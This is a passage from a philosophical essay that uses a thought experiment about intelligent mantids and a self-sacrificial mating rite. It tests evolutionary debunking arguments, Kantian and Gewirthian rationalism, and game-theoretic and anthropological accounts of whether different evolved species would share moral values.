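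The usual complaint is that these accounts are circular. Suppose a shopkeeper checks his scales with a bag marked "1 kg", and they read exactly one kilogram, but he marked the bag after weighing it on the same scales. Similarly, if someone relies on the belief that survival is good to show that evolution gave us true beliefs about value, they are using one of the beliefs in question.

A mantid could argue in the same way that giving oneself to one's mate is good, that selection led mantids to admire it, and that selection therefore led them to the truth. Humans who are not persuaded need to explain why their own version is better. Enoch's assumption is especially awkward for her, because selection favours reproduction, and in the mantids' past it favoured males who reproduced even though doing so killed them. Assuming instead that reproducing is good would support the rite while the young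 needed the meal, but not once paste was available.

Skarsaune tries to avoid circular reasoning by not assuming that pleasure is good. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, evolution has pushed many of our value judgments towards the truth. If not, many or most of them are false anyway, including the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. A realist can admit that she would be badly wrong in the second case without conceding anything strange.

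This is a good answer to the charge that realism leads inevitably to scepticism, but it doesn't tell us which of the two cases we are in. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, argues that the philosopher Andrew Moon's version of the third-factor reply works only if we accept externalism about defeaters. A defeater is something that takes away a person's justification for a belief. Roughly, externalists think that whether she has one can depend on facts she may not be aware of, such as how reliable her moral sense is. If they are right, a human whose moral sense is reliable might keep her justification while a mantid lost hers, though neither could tell by introspection which case she was in.

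Street anticipated the appeal to pain, arguing that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature is inclined to take it as a reason to make it stop. On her view, the badness of pain depends on an attitude, so it isn't the independent fact that a realist needs. Skarsaune replies that few realists meant to deny that it depends on an attitude. They think that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it, but they don't claim that it would be bad if nobody disliked it. *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (Shafer-Landau 2012) defines realism in a way that allows for this, since a creature's dislike may help to make a sensation painful without making it true that pain is bad.

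The reply from pleasure and pain doesn't cover everything. Skarsaune admits that evolution may have misled people about matters where these feelings play less part, though he thinks its influence is weaker there. For instance, Christian ethics tells people not to repay harm with harm, and most people he knows reject the idea that outsiders matter less. Pleasure and pain would give mantids and humans much in common, including reasons to treat wounds and comfort children, but would not show whether a male mantid owes his life to a rite. Wielenberg's account of rights wouldn't show this either. The male has the abilities that are supposed to guarantee rights, so his neighbours may not drag him to his death, but people can often give away what they have a right to keep.

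### Would lions ever become moral judges?

A realist can also question whether the troubling alternatives are possible. Rick Searle's post *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?*, on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, describes how Wielenberg answers Street's animal examples in his book *Robust Ethics*. Lions and bonobos lack the nuclear family, and the primatologist Frans de Waal thinks the bond between male and female parents was essential to human reproductive success and sets humans apart from other apes. Wielenberg infers that a species that makes moral judgments may need a history very different from a lion's or a bonobo's. He says social insects are so different from us that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature would allow a moral species to evolve from them.

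On Searle's reading, a long childhood matters because children who need years of care and teaching also need a pair of parents and help from other adults, and people notice moral truths through this dependence on one another. The mantids only partly fit this description, because their young might spend years with their mothers and neighbours, but a father's bond with the mother ends when she eats him. Wielenberg could reasonably doubt that such a species would ever hold moral beliefs.

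This would weaken the contingency argument, because humans could not have evolved into reflective mantids if such creatures are impossible. But Street could still make her other point, because even if a long childhood is necessary for having moral beliefs, it doesn't follow that the beliefs it produces are true.

Searle raises a different problem in Utopia or Dystopia. If only creatures with such a peculiar family life can see moral truths, humans may be the only species in the universe that can. He thinks this conflicts with the Copernican principle, the assumption that humans don't occupy a special place in the universe. He would prefer moral truth to be more like mathematics, which very different minds might discover.

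Rarity alone is a weak objection. As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species that understands calculus, and this is no reason to doubt calculus. The more serious difficulty is explaining why only creatures that raise children in a certain way could recognize a truth that doesn't depend on minds. Perhaps caring for helpless children makes it easier to notice that others matter. But a species that never had to care for anyone might say that child-rearing had made humans sentimental, and Wielenberg would need to show that this species was missing something.

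### Does moral progress show that humans track the truth?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks history provides evidence of moral knowledge. According to Cofnas, Huemer argues that societies with very different traditions have moved towards liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people have come to recognise that liberalism is objectively correct. Huemer argues that this convergence would be hard to explain if evolution and local custom alone shaped moral beliefs.

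Cofnas explains the convergence on liberal values without appealing to moral truth. Many people are drawn to these values because they benefit from them. Societies also become better at suppressing violence as they grow richer and more advanced, and people in safe, prosperous places find it easier to empathise with others. Empathy encourages liberal values. A realist may say that empathy helps people see moral truths, but Cofnas thinks beliefs based on empathy face an evolutionary debunking argument of their own. He concludes that the convergence supports neither realism nor antirealism.

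Cofnas's explanation seems plausible, though self-interest alone wouldn't explain why people sometimes support reforms that leave them worse off. Empathy has to explain those cases, so the strength of his argument depends largely on whether empathy is a guide to moral truth. Huemer could ask why understanding one another better would lead people away from the truth. Cofnas could answer that people feel more empathy for some victims than for others who suffer just as much.

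Human history can't easily settle this, because all human societies share the same evolved capacity for empathy. Convergence among mantids would be more informative. Suppose they moved towards letting males refuse, even though nobody gained from the change and they hadn't evolved any tendency to feel for a frightened male. Neither of Cofnas's proposed causes would explain this, and Huemer's explanation would look better.

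### What would follow for the visitor?

The mantids make it easier to imagine the alternatives, but Street's argument does not depend on them. It applies to every value that selection has shaped, including the love of children that the two species share. If it succeeds, a realist on either planet has reason to doubt nearly all her values. The visitor could avoid this doubt by giving up realism, as Street recommends, but she could then no longer say that her host has missed a truth that holds regardless of what anyone values.

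If the contingency argument is the only one that succeeds, the mantids matter more, because they help to show which beliefs are in doubt. The visitor could still trust that children should eat and that kindness deserves to be returned, since her host agrees. But she should be less sure that a male owes nothing to the rite. This wouldn't be a reason to adopt the mantids' view, because her host would have just as much reason to doubt it.

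If both arguments fail, the visitor may keep her belief, but her host may be able to keep hers too, since most of the replies would help either of them. Mantids can start from their own moral beliefs, as Lillehammer recommends, and they can point out that pleasure is good and that reasoning creatures have rights. To show that humans are more likely to judge the rite correctly, a realist has to find something in human history that helped humans see the truth and that mantids lacked. One suggestion, from Wielenberg, is a long childhood with two parents. The host would probably reply that growing up with a living father biases humans by making them sentimental about fathers.

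## Are there values that every rational being must accept?

If some value came with reason itself, anyone able to argue would have to accept it, regardless of upbringing. Kant thought morality was like this. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that the command not to lie binds all rational beings, not only humans. He concludes that its basis can't be human nature or the circumstances humans live in, and he looks for it in reason alone.

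### Kant on other planets

Kant took these other rational beings seriously. *Kant's wager* (2016) quotes his remark that he might well bet everything he had that some of the planets we see are inhabited. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), he ranked their inhabitants. He supposed that worlds near the centre of a system formed from coarser matter and had feeble-minded inhabitants, while worlds farther out had "the more perfect classes of rational beings", a phrase quoted by the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info. Humans came in the middle. Kant wondered whether only a middling species could sin, since those below might be too dull to be responsible and those above too wise to be tempted. He thought the inhabitants of Mars might also be in this middle position.

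Kant returned to the subject in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798). *Kant's Aliens* (Clark, 2001) quotes a passage in which he calls the problem of describing the human species' character insoluble, because it would require comparing humans with a second rational species, and we have no experience of one. At the end of the *Anthropology*, he imagines a rational species whose members can't think without speaking their thoughts aloud, whether awake or asleep, alone or in company.

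Kant imagined aliens who could only think aloud, and he couldn't see how they would live in peace unless they were as pure as angels. Cohen (2008), in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, explains that people's habit of hiding their thoughts makes both deceit and polite society possible. She adds that the aliens' society might survive if their etiquette changed, for instance if telling someone he was ugly no longer counted as rude.

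These aliens could hardly lie, so the command not to lie would have little effect on their behavior, though in Kant's view it would still apply to them. In *Kant y los otros seres racionales*, Herrero Olivera (2021) writes that Kant divides the study of morals into a pure part, about the will of any rational being, and an empirical part, about the human will. Cobbe made a similar division when she compared ethics with geometry.

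In a second answer on AskPhilosophers, Greenberg (2011) takes Kant's view to imply that no rational species could evolve with moral judgments different from everyone else's. But Kant needs to claim only that mantids who reasoned without mistakes would arrive at the same moral law. He thought all humans had the same practical reason, yet he knew that they disagreed and made excuses for themselves, and a whole species might do so too.

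### Does the rite pass Kant's tests?

Kant called this law the categorical imperative, meaning a command that holds whatever a person wants. In one of his several versions, the formula of universal law, people must act only on a maxim that they could also will everyone to follow. A maxim is the principle behind an act, including the act's purpose.

A maxim can fail Kant's universal law test in two ways. Suppose someone borrows money on a promise he means to break. He can't consistently conceive of everyone doing this, because nobody would believe such promises and he wouldn't get the loan. Someone who never helps others can conceive of a world in which nobody helps, but Kant thinks such a person can't will it, since he will sooner or later need help himself.

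The rite doesn't fail in the first way, because if every male gives himself to his mate, the species carries on and the next generation can do the same. The maxim has to specify who gives and who eats, since two mates can't eat each other, but that is no more suspicious than "Repay what you borrow" applying only to borrowers.

The rite may fail in the second way. Kant held that a rational being necessarily wants its abilities to develop, because they are useful for all sorts of purposes. A law that ended every father's life after his first mating would waste forty years of his abilities and deprive the young of a teacher. But Kant also left people much freedom to decide which abilities to develop and what to use them for. A male could say that he has developed his, and that the rite is what he wants to do with his life.

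Kant's own argument against suicide doesn't settle the matter. He considers a man who kills himself out of self-love because his life promises more trouble than pleasure. Kant says the function of self-love is to keep people alive, so a law of nature by which it destroyed them would contradict itself. Few of Kant's readers find this convincing, and it doesn't apply to the mantid male, who isn't acting out of self-love.

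Under the formula of humanity, people must treat humanity, in themselves or anyone else, never merely as a means but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because anyone who buys bread uses a baker as a means.

In the provisioning version, the male turns himself into food, which looks like a clear case of using a person as a means, though Kant was unsure about sacrifices for others. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he asks whether Curtius, who in Roman legend leapt into a chasm to save his city, murdered himself, but he doesn't answer. A male whose death saves three more young in every ten is in a similar position.

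If mantids value the rite for its own sake, we can less easily say that the male uses himself as a means, because his death serves no further purpose. One Kantian might compare him to a martyr, who respects his own reason by doing what he believes is right even if he dies for it. Another might reply that he destroys a rational being for a custom, and that Kant never thought consent was enough to make what a person does to himself permissible. Both could quote Kant in support, so even if the categorical imperative binds the mantids, they could follow it sincerely and still disagree about the rite.

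### Must anyone who acts value humanity?

Kant's formulas bind the mantids only if reason really does commit everyone to them. Korsgaard tried to show that it does in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starting from nothing more than the fact that a creature acts. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, divides her argument into three phases. In the first, she argues that a free agent must act on some principle. She admits that this isn't yet morality, since an egoist can act on the principle of always promoting her own interests. The second phase is meant to show that each agent must value her own humanity. Stern sets out one version of it roughly like this:

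1. You can't act unless you take some impulse to be a reason.
2. You can't take an impulse to be a reason unless it fits some way in which you identify yourself, such as being a mother or a doctor.
3. You can't adopt any particular identity like this unless you also identify yourself as human.
4. You can't do that unless you value your humanity.
5. So you must value your humanity if you are to act at all.

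Suppose a male feels drawn to the rite and takes this as a reason because he thinks of himself as a good mate. He may then ask why being a good mate should guide his life. Korsgaard answers that he needs some such identity in order to act, and that he can treat this need as a reason only if he values being the kind of creature that has it.

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, follows Kant in using "humanity" for the capacity to choose one's ends by reason, so the argument covers mantids too. When she writes that only human beings are moral animals, she is comparing them with the other animals on Earth, and she means that only humans can act on principles and therefore act well or badly. She also argues that people must value all sentient beings as ends in themselves, which would include ordinary mantises if they can feel anything.

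Many readers doubt that the condition of all value must itself be valuable. In an earlier version of the argument, quoted in Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Korsgaard traced the goodness of everything people choose back to their power of rational choice, and inferred that this power must be good unconditionally. Timmermann, in *Value without regress* (2006), denies that Kant argued this way and thinks he was wise not to. Korsgaard now defends this inference differently. She says that valuing a person means treating what matters to them as mattering, so if you pursue your own interests just because they are yours, you are already treating yourself as someone who matters.

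That is plausible, but it shows only that each agent values herself. The third phase is supposed to extend this to everyone, and Stern says critics have probably dismissed it more brusquely than any other part. Korsgaard borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. She claims that an egoist's reasons would be private in a similar way, and so wouldn't be reasons at all. The philosopher John Skorupski replies that other people can understand an egoist's reasons and could accept that she has them. A chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen, but she doesn't have to help him do it.

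If this step succeeded, mantids would have to value the humanity of human males, and could hardly drag them to a rite they didn't want. The implications for a willing male mantid are less clear. The visitor would have to value his capacity to choose, which the rite destroys. But on Korsgaard's recent account, she would also have to treat what matters to him as mattering, and nothing matters to him more than the rite.

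The argument wouldn't establish realism either, because a value could bind every agent in the universe without being independent of agents. Stern explains that Korsgaard doesn't dispute David Hume's remark that human life is "of no greater importance to the universe than that of an oyster". She compares value to colour, which nobody can find by opening someone's skull, and claims only that anyone who acts must see value from the inside.

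### From agency to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that an agent who denied other people's rights would contradict herself. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument of his *Reason and Morality* (1978). Anyone who acts has some purpose that she thinks worth achieving. Whatever it is, she needs freedom, meaning control over what she does through her own informed and unforced choice. She also needs well-being, which includes life, health and food, as well as whatever else keeps up or extends her ability to act. From her own point of view, she then has to reason as follows:

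1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have them.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have a right to them.
5. All agents have a right to them.

She can't stop at the fourth claim by saying that she has the right because she is clever or a mantid. According to Gewirth, being an agent with purposes is enough to support her claim, so it is enough to support anyone else's. Like Korsgaard, he claims that every rational agent has to accept the value, but he doesn't claim to have proved directly that it exists.

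Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, acknowledges that this argument has met with "widespread scepticism" and calls its first stage, which concerns necessary goods, the least controversial. Critics most often attack the move from needing something to having a right to it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming to need something is different in kind from claiming a right to it, and that claiming a right makes sense only where people already have rules about rights.

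Two shipwrecked sailors reach for a plank that will support only one of them. Each needs it to live and desperately wants the other to let go, but neither has to believe that the other *ought* to let go. Gewirth would say that a sailor who denies having a right to the plank thereby accepts drowning. That seems wrong, because he can fight to stay alive without thinking he has a moral right to the plank. More generally, it is hard to find a contradiction in the thinking of an agent who uses no moral concepts at all.

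If the argument worked, it would have clearer implications for the rite than Kant's formulas do. Beyleveld points out that Gewirth's principle lets agents damage their own freedom and well-being, unless this would do disproportionate harm to others against their will. He reads Kant's formula of humanity as forbidding such damage unless it is necessary to protect someone from an equal or greater harm. Before the paste is available, both principles might permit the male to die for his young. Afterwards, only Gewirth's principle permits it, on this reading of Kant.

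Gewirth would disagree with the mantids, however, about what a male owes. His principle requires people to help others who can't secure necessary goods themselves, but only when helping doesn't require a comparable sacrifice. A father who gives up his life sacrifices about as much as anyone can, so even when the young needed the meal, his death would have been a gift he didn't owe. The neighbours would also have to leave him free to refuse. They plainly couldn't tie him down. It is less certain whether they could shun him, but ruining the life of everyone who leaves is at least close to coercion.

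### Agony on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit looked for a preference that would be irrational whatever else a person wanted. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as anyone does, except that he never cares about those that will come on a Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony the next day over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be as bad as on any other day, and that he will hate it when it comes. His choice fits his preferences, but Parfit thinks it is irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

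Hume would have said that Parfit's man isn't irrational, however foolish he looks. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought a preference could be unreasonable only in a loose sense, if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose means that wouldn't work, and Parfit's man has made neither mistake.

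Street took Hume's side in a 2009 paper about people she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*. They include Parfit's man and a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. Their bizarre values fit together and rest on no factual error. Street suspects that people who call them irrational are picturing an ordinary human with something wrong with him. She argues that once we imagine such a being fully, it seems very strange, like an alien, but not irrational.

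*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes how she does this with Parfit's man. His preferences might change at midnight, in which case the Monday man and the Tuesday man are more or less in conflict. Another possibility is a creature called Indy, whose odd evolutionary history has given him regular periods of detachment from pain, which happen to fall on Tuesdays. He feels the pain but isn't troubled by it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so it seems quite sensible of him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

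The post objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. So he cares about how an experience feels and not about what day it is. The post tests this by having him choose between two sessions in a machine that controls his experiences. In one, he suffers intensely on a Tuesday while believing it is Wednesday, so his usual detachment doesn't help. In the other, he suffers moderately on a Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

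The post is right that Indy is too easy a case, so imagining him doesn't show that Parfit's man is rational. But Street could still ask what mistake the man makes when he picks Tuesday. Saying that the day is no reason to care less repeats Parfit's claim, and a Humean denies that such reasons exist apart from what someone cares about. Many people find the claim too obvious to need an argument. If they are right, at least one preference is irrational for anyone, human or alien.

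Parfit's example is not enough to show that the mantids are irrational. They mourn males who die in accidents and pay doctors to lengthen lives, yet make an exception for a male who has just mated, which can look as arbitrary as making an exception for one day of the week. But the man in Parfit's example gives Tuesday's agony no weight at all, while the mantids do give weight to the male's forty years and admire his gift partly because he gives up so much. They think something else is more important, and a human can disagree with them about that.

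### Is pain bad from every standpoint?

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that anyone who can relieve a person's severe pain has a reason to do so. On his account, the sufferer seems to object to how the pain feels rather than to the fact that it is his. If he imagines his situation from the outside, as one in which somebody is in agony, the agony still seems bad.

Given Street's own account of what makes a sensation painful, it is hard to deny that any reasoner that can feel pain will see a reason to avoid its own pain. The disputed step, as with Korsgaard and Gewirth, is the move from one's own case to everyone else's. A selfish mantid could agree that her pain gives her a reason to stop it, and that the visitor's pain gives the visitor a reason to stop it, yet see no reason to help.

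Nagel had earlier compared this selfishness with imprudence. If I have a reason now to avoid a pain that I will feel next year, then a pain that I am not currently feeling can give me a reason. Other people's pains might give me reasons too. *The Politics of the Self* describes creatures that test the comparison. "Anchorites" are indifferent to one another. "Super-Anchorites" live in brief moments, and at each moment they care only about what happens to them then. If Super-Anchorites are irrational to ignore their own futures, perhaps Anchorites are irrational to ignore one another. But a Humean can say that neither kind is irrational. Super-Anchorites would presumably not live long, since they wouldn't look for tomorrow's food, but that wouldn't show that they had reasoned badly.

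### Singer on impartial reason

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think reason leads people to consider more than their own interests. In "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012), they defend Sidgwick's principle that each person ought to give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, unless the other person's good is smaller or less certain. Sidgwick thought this principle was self-evident, but he found egoism just as hard to reject, which troubled him for the rest of his career.

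De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to use evolution to break the tie between egoism and impartial benevolence. They trust an intuition most when it seems self-evident after careful reflection, when other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and when no evolutionary or similar process explains why people would believe it whether or not it was true. Natural selection readily explains why creatures favour themselves, their children and those who return favours, but not why people would believe that a stranger's good matters as much as their own, since anyone who acted on that belief would seem to leave fewer descendants. They suggest that people discovered impartial benevolence by reasoning, an ability that evolved because it was useful for other things. On this view, Street's debunking argument undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence.

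The lack of an evolutionary explanation isn't much evidence by itself, since selection doesn't explain a passion for prime-numbered heaps of pebbles either. The argument therefore relies more on the agreement of other thinkers, drawn from moral traditions in several parts of the world. But all these thinkers were human, and it would be much better evidence if mantid philosophers had independently arrived at the same principle.

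Guy Kahane's "Evolution and Impartiality" (2014) raises a more serious difficulty. Benevolence is the principle that we should promote everyone's good, so it has no content until we know what is good for anyone. The most obvious answer is that suffering is bad. But evolution can explain that belief as easily as it explains self-interest, because animals that didn't mind injuries were more likely to die from them. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, it discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and we no longer know what benevolence should promote. If that belief can survive such an explanation, perhaps egoism can too.

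De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that people know pain is bad from feeling it, not from finding the idea plausible on reflection. This makes pain different from most things people value. But when I feel pain, I learn most directly that it is bad for me, and an egoist could say that his concern for himself rests on the same experience.

### A rite without pain

Suppose these philosophers are right about pain and the mantids agree. Their chemists invent an anaesthetic, so the male feels nothing after his mate's first touch. Everybody approves of the anaesthetic, including the visitor, but she still thinks he shouldn't go through with the mating.

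She can no longer object to his pain, because he feels none. If pain were the only bad thing and nothing were good, she would even have reason to favour the rite, since forty more years would bring him some pain, such as toothache and grief. To explain what is wrong with his death, she has to say that he will miss things worth having.

The obvious thing to add is pleasure. On the earlier figures, the male gives up 400 units of pleasure to gain 50, but an impartial calculation has to include everyone else. If each guest at the ceremony gets 5 units from it, and nobody would otherwise have gained from his company, the rite increases total pleasure whenever more than 70 guests attend. Few people who object to the rite would withdraw the objection if more guests came. In practice his friends would miss him for years, and they could hold a party instead, so the pleasure would probably count against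 the rite. But this depends on how much mantids would enjoy the party, which a mantid who accepted impartial benevolence could reasonably dispute.

Benevolence can also make matters worse. A mantid who believes that the gift is the best thing in a male's life, and who cares about a stranger's good as much as her own, will want males everywhere to have the chance to give it, and may feel sorry for human men. She lacks a correct view of what is good for them or, failing that, a principle like Gewirth's that would make her ask them first.

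Consistency and taking the means to one's ends are probably better candidates for requirements on every reasoner than any of these values. Korsgaard describes a man who can't see how "if A then B" and "A" lead to "B". Adding that rule to his premises won't help him, because he would still have to apply it to reach a conclusion. The requirement to take the means to one's ends is similar, and Humeans can accept it as readily as Kantians. Street, a Humean, treats it as part of valuing anything.

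These requirements settle the provisioning version once the paste is available, but they settle very little if the mantids value the rite for its own sake. The next strongest candidate is probably the badness of one's own pain, since it is hard to see how a creature could feel pain and find nothing bad about it. Concern for other people's pain and respect for their choices would restrain the mantids more, but both depend on a step from one's own case to everyone else's, which critics have attacked in one argument after another. Even if that step is sound, a male who wants the rite for its own sake can accept that pain is bad and that nobody may force him, and still take the anaesthetic and go through with the rite.

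## Does living together push evolved minds towards the same rules?

A selfish mantid may see nothing in her neighbour's pain that gives her a reason to help, and it is hard to prove her wrong. But if the neighbour can stop guarding the mantid's eggs, or warn the village about her, the mantid has a self-interested reason to behave decently, whether or not Kant's moral theory is right. Members of any intelligent species that lives in groups would have such reasons. If those reasons are strong enough, very different species might develop similar rules, just as fish and dolphins evolved similar shapes.

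### Two hunters and a shared larder

Suppose two mantids hunt separately and agree to pool their food each evening. Either can cheat by hiding part of her catch. The table gives one mantid's benefits in arbitrary units, and the other's benefits mirror hers.

| | The other shares | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| She shares | 3 | 0 |
| She cheats | 5 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two hunters will never deal with each other again, she does better by cheating whatever the other does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. The other hunter can reason the same way, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

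Now suppose that after each evening there is a chance d that they will pool their food again. Both follow an unforgiving strategy, which is to share until the other cheats and then never share again. If she always shares, she can expect

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

If she cheats tonight she gets 5, but from tomorrow neither of them shares and she gets 1 each evening. She can then expect

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

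Sharing is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so cooperation holds when

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If d is 0.75, the hunters can expect to pool their food four times in all, and a hunter gets 12 by sharing and 8 by cheating. If d is 0.2, she gets 3.75 by sharing and 5.25 by cheating, so she cheats.

It matters that neither knows which evening will be the last. If both knew they would stop after the tenth, neither would lose anything by cheating that evening. Each would then expect the other to cheat on the tenth whatever happened on the ninth, so both would cheat on the ninth as well, and so on back to the first.

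The threshold is the same for any creature, human or not, that has these payoffs and can recognise a partner and remember what she did. But the calculation shows only that cooperation can last once it has begun. Two hunters who always cheat can also go on that way, because if one of them started sharing on her own, she would get 0 instead of 1.

### What returning favours requires

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could favour helping an unrelated animal that is likely to return the help later. Biologists call this reciprocity, or reciprocal altruism. According to Curry's *Morality as Natural History* (2004), Trivers argued that gratitude, sympathy, guilt, the desire for revenge and the sense of fairness could be adaptations for cooperation.

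Each emotion would have a fairly clear role in the hunters' case. Gratitude prompts a hunter to repay a meal. Guilt prompts a cheat to make amends before her partner gives up on her. Anger makes the threat to stop sharing believable, because an angry partner will carry it out even when she would gain more by continuing to share.

Reciprocity also gives partners a reason to value honesty. The unforgiving strategy deters a hunter from hiding food only if she expects her partner to find out. So we should expect reciprocating creatures to care whether others tell the truth, and to gossip about liars and punish them.

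They should also learn to forgive. If each evening has a one-in-twenty chance of going wrong by accident, the chance of getting through twenty evenings without a mistake is only about 36%. A single mistake ends the sharing for good if both hunters are unforgiving, but partners who accept an apology can keep sharing.

Fairness concerns how partners should divide what they have. Two equally strong hunters who want the same carcass would usually each do better by splitting it evenly than by fighting over it. When one is stronger, she can hold out for more. A sense of fairness that arose from bargaining might therefore favour equal shares only between equally strong partners.

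### Seven rules in sixty societies

If cooperation produces similar rules wherever creatures live together, human societies should at least agree with one another about those rules. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They predicted that people everywhere would consider each of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour morally good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. They included bravery and deference because rivals can settle a dispute without a serious fight if they display their strength and the weaker one backs down.

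They used an archive of anthropologists' reports and chose 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained anthropologist who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and noted whether each described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

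They had 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour counted as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry later extended the analysis to 256 societies in *Moral universals* (2024). They built a dictionary for each of the seven values, with words such as "clan" for family and "mediator" for fairness, and had a computer count these words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each value appeared.

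| Value | 60 societies, read by people | The same 60, read by computer | All 256, read by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The computer identified too many paragraphs. Human readers had found 138 that praised helping family, whereas the computer picked out 579, only 110 of which the human readers had also identified. For bravery, the gap is also partly due to the later study's definition, which included generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the computer probably overcounted by about as much in the 196 new societies, so the true figures there are likely to resemble those for the original 60.

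The low figure for fairness doesn't mean that most societies are indifferent to it, because Curry and colleagues counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and left out much general praise for sharing. Anthropologists also don't write down everything they see, and societies with longer records tended to show more of the seven values. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods across 15 cultures, warns that research of this kind suffers from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding.

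Even so, nobody found a society that despised loyalty or admired cowardice. This is strong evidence against the idea that human morality can take any form.

It is weaker evidence that morality is nothing but cooperation. Under the theory, people can condemn a cooperative act that gets in the way of greater cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk thieves similarly, saying that respect for dominance outweighed respect for property. In a comment published with their paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom says he is unsure what would refute the theory. He also notes that rats and dogs cooperate but presumably have no notion of right and wrong, so the need to cooperate can't be enough to explain morality.

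People who share a value can also disagree about what it requires. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two other psychologists who commented on the paper, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a joint reward. Both players valued fairness, but the one who did more work thought it fairer to divide the reward in proportion to the work, while the one who did less thought it fairer to divide it equally.

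### Two hundred and fifty-six societies, one species

Anthropologists who compare societies face Galton's problem. Two societies may share a custom because one copied it from the other or because both inherited it from the same ancestors, in which case they aren't independent evidence. Curry and colleagues chose their 60 societies partly to reduce this problem.

A survey of any set of human societies cannot show what other species would value, because all humans inherited their emotions from the same ancestors. A survey of 256 societies would also find that people everywhere have ten fingers, but that would not show that intelligent aliens do. We would learn more about other species' values from studying one mantid village than from studying another two hundred human ones.

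The seven values might be common because all societies face the same problems, or because all humans have the same inherited feelings about relatives and rivals. Both explanations predict the human evidence, so we can't use that evidence to decide between them. Defenders of the theory can fairly point out that its prediction came from game theory, which applies to any species, and that the human evidence confirmed it, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation. To separate the two, we would need creatures that face the same problems with different feelings.

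Other animals on Earth help only a little with this question, but they show that evolution can solve one problem in several ways. Octopuses and humans both have eyes that work like a camera, while bees have eyes with thousands of tiny lenses. Honeybees cooperate at least as closely as humans do, but mostly because they are relatives, and they don't make promises. As Smith and Kurzban mention, the burying beetle looks after its larvae by killing some and feeding them to the rest, a way of helping family that would horrify most humans.

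The list of problems might change too. In a reply to Brin in *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species whose young hatch by themselves, like frogs, and begin learning from adults only later, so nobody knows whose children are whose. Such a species could hardly have duties to relatives, and Barkow thinks it could never develop a hereditary aristocracy. It would still need ways to share food and settle quarrels.

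### Is a radically different morality impossible?

Richards goes much further than the evidence from human societies. He rejects Ruse and Wilson's examples of cannibal and parricidal aliens, arguing that moral judgments are objective and bind everyone, and that we "cannot even coherently conceive" of an alien morality fundamentally different from ours.

The hunters' game gives him some support. If the members of a species admired betraying partners and despised anyone who returned a favour, they would soon have no partners. They could then hardly store food, and building a radio telescope would be even harder. Barkow similarly argues that any species humans could talk to across space must be social and cooperative, because it must have advanced technology, which takes knowledge built up over generations.

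But that is an argument about what could survive, whereas Richards claims that we can't conceive of the alternative. Readers of Yudkowsky's story can easily understand the Babyeaters, who think it good to eat their children. Richards might reply that the Babyeaters, who value friendship and honour, aren't *fundamentally* different from humans. If so, the mantids aren't either, and Richards disagrees with Ruse and Wilson less than he seems to. He would be denying that a morality could exist without loyalty or trust, while they would be saying that a species with both might also eat its dead or kill its fathers.

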